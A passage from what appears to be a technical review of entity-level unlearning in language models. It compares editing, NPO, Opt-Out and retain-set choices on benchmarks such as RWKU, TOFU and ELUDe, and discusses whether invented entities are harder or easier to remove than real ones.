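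Forgetting was complete in both cases, but wider coverage reduced the damage to other knowledge. On the Llama model, accuracy on facts about other people was 86 percent with the fixed relations and 70 percent without them. The method also trains on the model's general descriptions of the person and keeps asking for new triplets during unlearning. It can therefore remove the knowledge completely even when the initial list is incomplete, but it probably needs more updates, and those updates harm other knowledge.

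### Making the deletion spread

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the forget set short and uses model editing to extend its effect beyond the facts it lists. Model editing calculates a change to particular weights from a formula, rather than training the model step by step. The method edits the MLP layers, which the paper's tests suggest hold most of the facts about an entity. Each of these layers works roughly like a lookup table. A mention of Jackie Chan produces a pattern of activation called a key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a value that contributes facts about Chan. The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that the same key leads the model to answer "Unknown".

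The method takes facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, and turns them into prompts in several wordings. It records the key for each prompt at the last token of the person's name. Since many of the keys are nearly alike, it uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary, and keeps the prompts whose keys are strongest in those directions. For each remaining prompt $j$, it looks for a change $\delta_j$ to the model's internal state that makes "Unknown" the likely answer. The edit then combines all these changes:

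$$\Delta = R K_f^\top \left(K_r K_r^\top + K_f K_f^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_f$ are the keys, and the columns of $R$ are the changes $\delta_j$, which the method divides among the layers it edits. $K_r$ contains keys from 100,000 unrelated facts and keeps the edit small in directions that other knowledge uses.

The formula shows how the edit can reach a fact that was not on the list. A new question about the person produces some key $k$, and the edit shifts the layer's output by

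$$\Delta k = \sum_j a_j(k)\, \delta_j$$

where the weight $a_j(k)$ depends on how much $k$ resembles the key for prompt $j$. If the new question names the person, its key should resemble many of the recorded ones, and the shift is a blend of their changes. When the method works out each $\delta_j$ separately, the changes can point in different directions and partly cancel in the blend. Han and colleagues therefore add a penalty while searching for each $\delta_j$:

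$$L_{\text{cons}} = \lambda \left\| (h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i<j} (h_i + \delta_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's internal state on prompt $j$ before editing. The penalty grows as the edited state moves away from the average of the $h_j$, so the prompts push the model towards a common state.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, removing 100 people from RWKU one at a time:

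| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |

Consistency-aware editing caused more forgetting than the earlier editing methods MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, but also did more damage to neighbours. Its forget score was ten points lower than NPO's, with almost the same neighbour score. The instruction caused slightly more forgetting, but it did far more damage to neighbours and leaves the weights unchanged.

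Since the method teaches the model to answer "Unknown", a low ROUGE score could just reflect refusals. Two other results give some evidence of a deeper change. The model assigned clearly lower probability to text about the removed person, but the same probability as before to unrelated text. Its score on multiple-choice questions, which a habit of refusing should affect less, fell from 76 to 30.

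Editing's lead over other methods is less secure than the table suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing scored 19.8 for forgetting, where lower is better, and 64.7 for neighbours, against 22.5 and 66.0 for NPO. Han and colleagues also ran a smaller test on ten people with Llama-3-8B, in which editing scored 12.9 and 53.5, against 15.5 and 63.4 for a version of NPO that trains against simulated attacks. Editing uses fewer resources, since it needs only about 70 prompts per person and no full fine-tuning, but ten points on neighbours is a large loss for a gain of less than three on forgetting.

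The exact list seems to matter less for this method. With 70 prompts written by ChatGPT instead of facts from Wikidata, the score on ordinary questions still fell from 71.5 to 10.7. It's less clear how much of this drop is due to the consistency penalty, because changing its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 made little difference and there was no run with the weight at zero. Choosing the prompts by their keys rather than at random had a clearer benefit, mainly in preserving knowledge of neighbouring entities.

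The edit works less well when a question doesn't name the person. On Llama-3-8B, simple questions scored 9 after the edit, but reverse questions scored 30. Han and colleagues also single out aliases as difficult, but their results support this only on Llama-3.1-8B, where questions with aliases or other synonyms scored 23 and simple questions scored 10. This is probably because the method takes its keys from the person's name, and a description produces a different key.

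Deletion can also spread beyond the person being removed. Han and colleagues removed five people in sequence from one Llama-3-8B model and reported that later removals did not reverse earlier ones. But after the first three removals, which included Bruce Lee and Jackie Chan, the score for the fourth person had fallen from 85 to 26, although the model was still supposed to retain everything about that person. The fifth person's score had fallen only from 73 to 66.

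## Invented and real entities: which are harder to remove

Most tests of entity removal use invented people. Doubts about whether the results carry over to real people rest on an argument in three steps:

1. Benchmarks such as TOFU teach a model about its entities by fine-tuning, shortly before the unlearning starts.
2. Knowledge from fine-tuning is more fragile than knowledge from pre-training, the original training in which a model learns about real people.
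3. Success on such a benchmark may therefore overstate what a method does to a real entity.

Ma and colleagues assert the first two steps but not the third. They do ask for better ways to teach models about invented entities, so that the knowledge behaves more like pre-trained knowledge. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further and say benchmarks built on fine-tuned knowledge may overestimate how well existing methods work in practice.

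### Twenty authors and twenty celebrities

Ma and colleagues tested the second step on Llama2-7B-Base, the version of Llama2 without chat training. They taught it the TOFU authors and then removed 20 of them, one at a time. Separately, they removed 20 celebrities the model already knew. ChatGPT wrote question-answer pairs about the celebrities from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept 20 per person that the model could answer, to match the number TOFU has for each author. They unlearned on all 20 pairs for each author and celebrity, but a celebrity's pairs cover only a sample of what the model knows about that person.

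Their claim that fine-tuned entities are "more vulnerable" is based on how much removing one entity damaged others of the same kind. When they removed a celebrity, scores for other celebrities followed the same trend as scores for general knowledge. When they removed an invented author, three of the five methods (gradient difference, KL minimization and preference optimization) did more damage to the other invented authors than to general knowledge.

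This evidence fits poorly with the third step. If removing one invented author also damages the others, a method will look less precise on TOFU than it would on real people. TOFU would overstate forgetting only if the removed authors were easier to forget than celebrities, and Ma and colleagues don't argue that.

Similarity among the invented authors, as well as fragility, could explain the damage. They resemble one another far more than celebrities do, since they are all writers and GPT-4 wrote all their profiles from the same set of attributes. In the main experiment on Llama2-7B-Chat, preference optimization cut the ROUGE score for other invented authors from 0.98 to 0.08, but the probability of the true answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.72, and accuracy from 0.63 to 0.59. The model had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked like a TOFU question. For real authors, ROUGE fell only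 from 0.93 to 0.78.

The retain set may have contributed too. All three methods that did extra damage train on a retain set, which in the main experiment consisted of general trivia. Training on trivia could protect pre-trained knowledge, including knowledge of celebrities, while doing little for the invented authors. This can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent uses no retain set and produced the same imbalance on the chat model, where ROUGE fell from 0.98 to 0.64 for other invented authors but only from 0.93 to 0.88 for real ones.

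### Tests on models that take images

Two later comparisons also measure how well the models forget the targets themselves. Both use models that take images as well as text.

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 invented people and then removed 50 of them at once. In a separate run, they removed 20 celebrities that the original model knew well. Each person had ten questions, half of which included a photo of the person's face. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all lowered accuracy on the removed people in both runs. But on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the model lost at most about 10 percent of its original ability after the invented people were removed, and over 90 percent after the celebrities were removed.

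It's hard to know how much of that gap is due to pre-training. The number of people differed, although removing 50 should if anything do more damage than removing 20. A more serious problem is that the training method may have differed too. Kawakami and colleagues mention using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, for the invented people but not for the celebrities. If the celebrity runs changed all the weights, that alone could explain much of the damage.

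Their other results show that the general score is very sensitive to such choices. In one test, gradient ascent lowered the score from 75 to 71 when it updated both the language model and the layer connecting it to the image encoder, but to 49 when it updated only the language model. Removing invented people can also severely damage the model, which lost almost all of its general ability when they removed 50 in five successive batches of ten.

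Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison with the GEMMU benchmark. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, and used LoRA and the same training settings throughout. On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO made performance on the invented entities collapse within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. This is the best direct evidence for the second step, though Chew and colleagues note that fine-tuning all the weights might give different results from LoRA.

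Models could still be slow to forget real entities simply because the training settings were too gentle. When Chew and colleagues trained Qwen to answer "I don't know" about real fruits, three of the four learning rates barely changed its accuracy after eight passes through the training data, but the highest one worked.

Stronger settings can suppress real knowledge, but they also damage knowledge the model is meant to keep. After a separate search for each method's best settings, gradient difference cut LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture of the target from 75 to 4 percent. On the same kind of question about things it was meant to keep, accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent. A model that knew nothing about the target would score about 25 percent by guessing among four options, so even the 4 percent doesn't match ignorance.

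### Why fine-tuning might be cheaper to undo

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that removing pre-trained knowledge causes a loss of other knowledge that removing fine-tuned knowledge can avoid. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before any fine-tuning and $\theta_u$ the model after unlearning. Let $s_{\text{target}}$ measure knowledge of the entity and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ measure other knowledge. Unlearning succeeds if $s_{\text{target}}(\theta_u)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and the loss of other knowledge is $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)$.

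Fine-tuning a model on an invented entity moves its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which was never trained on the entity, so the removal loses none of the original model's other knowledge.

For a real entity, $\theta_0$ already has the knowledge, and its target score has to fall by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$. The argument makes three assumptions about any change $\delta$ to the weights near $\theta_0$:

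- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Forgetting therefore requires a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
- The model is already close to its best on other knowledge, so a move can improve $s_{\text{heldout}}$ by at most $\varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$ to a first approximation.
- Any move, in any direction, also lowers $s_{\text{heldout}}$ by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ relative to that approximation.

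The retention cost is then at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$. If $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$, the shortest move that achieves the forgetting gives a positive lower bound:

$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\gamma\,(\mu\gamma - 2K\varepsilon_0)}{2K^2} > 0$$

When $\varepsilon_0$ is negligible, forgetting twice as much makes the minimum cost four times as large.

The bound depends mostly on the third assumption, which rules out any direction in which the model could lose its knowledge of the entity and nothing else. The aim of unlearning is to find such a direction, and a model with billions of weights may well have some. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and present the bound as conditional on it.

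The result for invented entities has a different weakness. The damage from removal is zero only because it is measured from $\theta_0$, which leaves out everything else the fine-tuning taught. Going back to $\theta_0$ to remove one TOFU author would remove the other 199 as well. A company that had fine-tuned a model on its customer records would have the same problem if one customer asked for erasure.

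If the damage from removal is measured relative to the fine-tuned model instead, the three assumptions could also hold, since none of them depends on when the model learned about the target. Removing fine-tuned knowledge would then do less damage only if that knowledge were less entangled with the rest, which here means a smaller $\mu$. That is plausible, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

### How often the model saw the facts

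Experiments on text-only models suggest that repetition explains part of the difference. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. For a sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies as for each of the others, in varied wording. Everyone was invented and the models learned about them in the same training, so the comparison isolates the effect of frequency.

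The researchers then unlearned answers to questions such as who a person's employer was. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20 percent for frequent and rare people alike. But when the model had to complete a biography, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent people than on the rare ones. A variant of NPO showed a similar pattern. When the model was trained to say "I don't know", biography completion stayed at 98 percent or above for both groups, so this method had barely touched the underlying knowledge of anyone.

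Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared close together in that data. The frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare group. When unlearning did the same amount of damage to other abilities, the model kept more of the frequent facts. Where it stopped giving the right answer, it still almost always favoured "true" when asked whether that answer was correct.

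These experiments removed particular facts about many entities rather than everything about one, but they still complicate the comparison between invented and real people. Researchers pick celebrities because models have learned a lot about them, so celebrities are close to the hardest case. A private person with a single Wikipedia article, the kind Maini and colleagues had in mind, may be much easier to remove. TOFU's invented authors could be a better stand-in for that person than Taylor Swift is, though none of these experiments tested this.

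Some methods seem to work on both kinds of entity. Yamashita and colleagues report that their knowledge-triplet method removed both 20 TOFU authors and real people, and preserved other knowledge better than the methods they compared it with. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that LUNAR is equally effective on pre-trained data. LUNAR steers the model's internal response to an unwanted question towards its response to harmful or unverifiable questions. Redirecting a response probably depends less on how firmly the model has stored the facts, but it gives less reason to think that the facts are gone.

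### Protecting the neighbours

Real entities have neighbours in the real world, which TOFU's invented authors lack. *Opt-Out* introduced a dataset called ELUDe to measure how much unlearning an entity damages a model's knowledge of its neighbours. The dataset covers 20 people with some of the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia. Each has ten neighbours, chosen from the most-viewed people whose pages link to and from the target's page. Some neighbours are shared, so there are 144 in all. GPT-4o turned the pages into 15,651 question-answer pairs about the targets and 90,954 about the neighbours. That is nearly 800 pairs per target, compared with 20 in TOFU.

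The Opt-Out method adds a penalty to NPO with a retain set:

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}}(S_F) + L(S_R) + \lambda\, SW(\theta, \theta_0)$$

$SW$ approximates the Wasserstein distance between the current weights and the original ones. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if reshaping a pile of earth. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for billions of weights, so the method projects the weights onto random directions and compares the projections.

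The formula is meant to let the weights important for forgetting change a lot while the others stay the same, but it doesn't identify which weights are important. It also compares the two sets of weights as wholes, so weights could swap values without any penalty.

These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five people. The forgetting score combines probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio on the forget set, and the retention score combines the same measures on neighbours and general instructions. Higher is better in every column.

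| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction to refuse | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| NPO without retain data | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| NPO with retain data | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

The retain data made by far the largest difference, and without it NPO destroyed the model. The Wasserstein penalty raised the forgetting score by five points without reducing retention. Most of that gain came from the truth ratio, which rose from 66 to 75, while ROUGE fell only from 8.5 to 6.3 and probability hardly changed. The Wasserstein distance in particular may not be needed, since a penalty on the largest single change in the weights reached 86.3 for forgetting and 45.4 for retention.

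The forgetting score also uses the same pairs as training, so in Ma and colleagues' terms this is an instance-level test, though with a much longer list of pairs than usual. *Opt-Out* acknowledges that the model can produce gibberish after unlearning, which by itself lowers ROUGE.

Another experiment removed the neighbours from the retain data and left only general instructions. Forgetting and the benchmark scores stayed about the same, but the retention score dropped sharply. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would miss most of the damage to neighbours.

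Related people may not even be the ones who suffer most. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, removed ten famous people from Llama-3-8B and compared the damage to three kinds of question. If J. K. Rowling is a target, these could be:

- a question about someone in the same profession, such as the river where Mark Twain piloted steamboats;
- a question about a linked person, such as Emma Watson's first lead role;
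- a question with the same sentence structure as one in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

The study measured structural similarity by masking the names and counting the character edits needed to turn one question into the other. It tuned four methods (gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and training on "I don't know") to similar levels of forgetting. Performance dropped more on questions with the same structure than on the other two kinds, which were affected about equally. It dropped most on questions that shared both structure and a profession or link.

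Paraphrasing the questions didn't remove the pattern, so wording can't be the whole cause. The paraphrases still test recall of the same kind of fact, and the methods may be damaging the model's ability to recall anyone's birth date.

Chang and Lee found the same pattern on TOFU, which is another reason to doubt that fragility explains Ma and colleagues' result. TOFU's profiles all cover the same attributes, so removing one author means training against the kinds of question used to test the model on all the others. Separating the effect of this overlap from that of fine-tuning would require equally uniform questions about the celebrities.

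The finding also suggests a better retain set. Chang and Lee tried one made of questions with the same structure as those in the forget set. The model kept more of its performance on such questions than it did with the other retain sets, by an average of 14.7 points with ordinary training and 7.35 points with a KL penalty. It also did about as well or better on questions about related people. Questions with the same structure are easy to write because they require only the forget set and some unrelated names.
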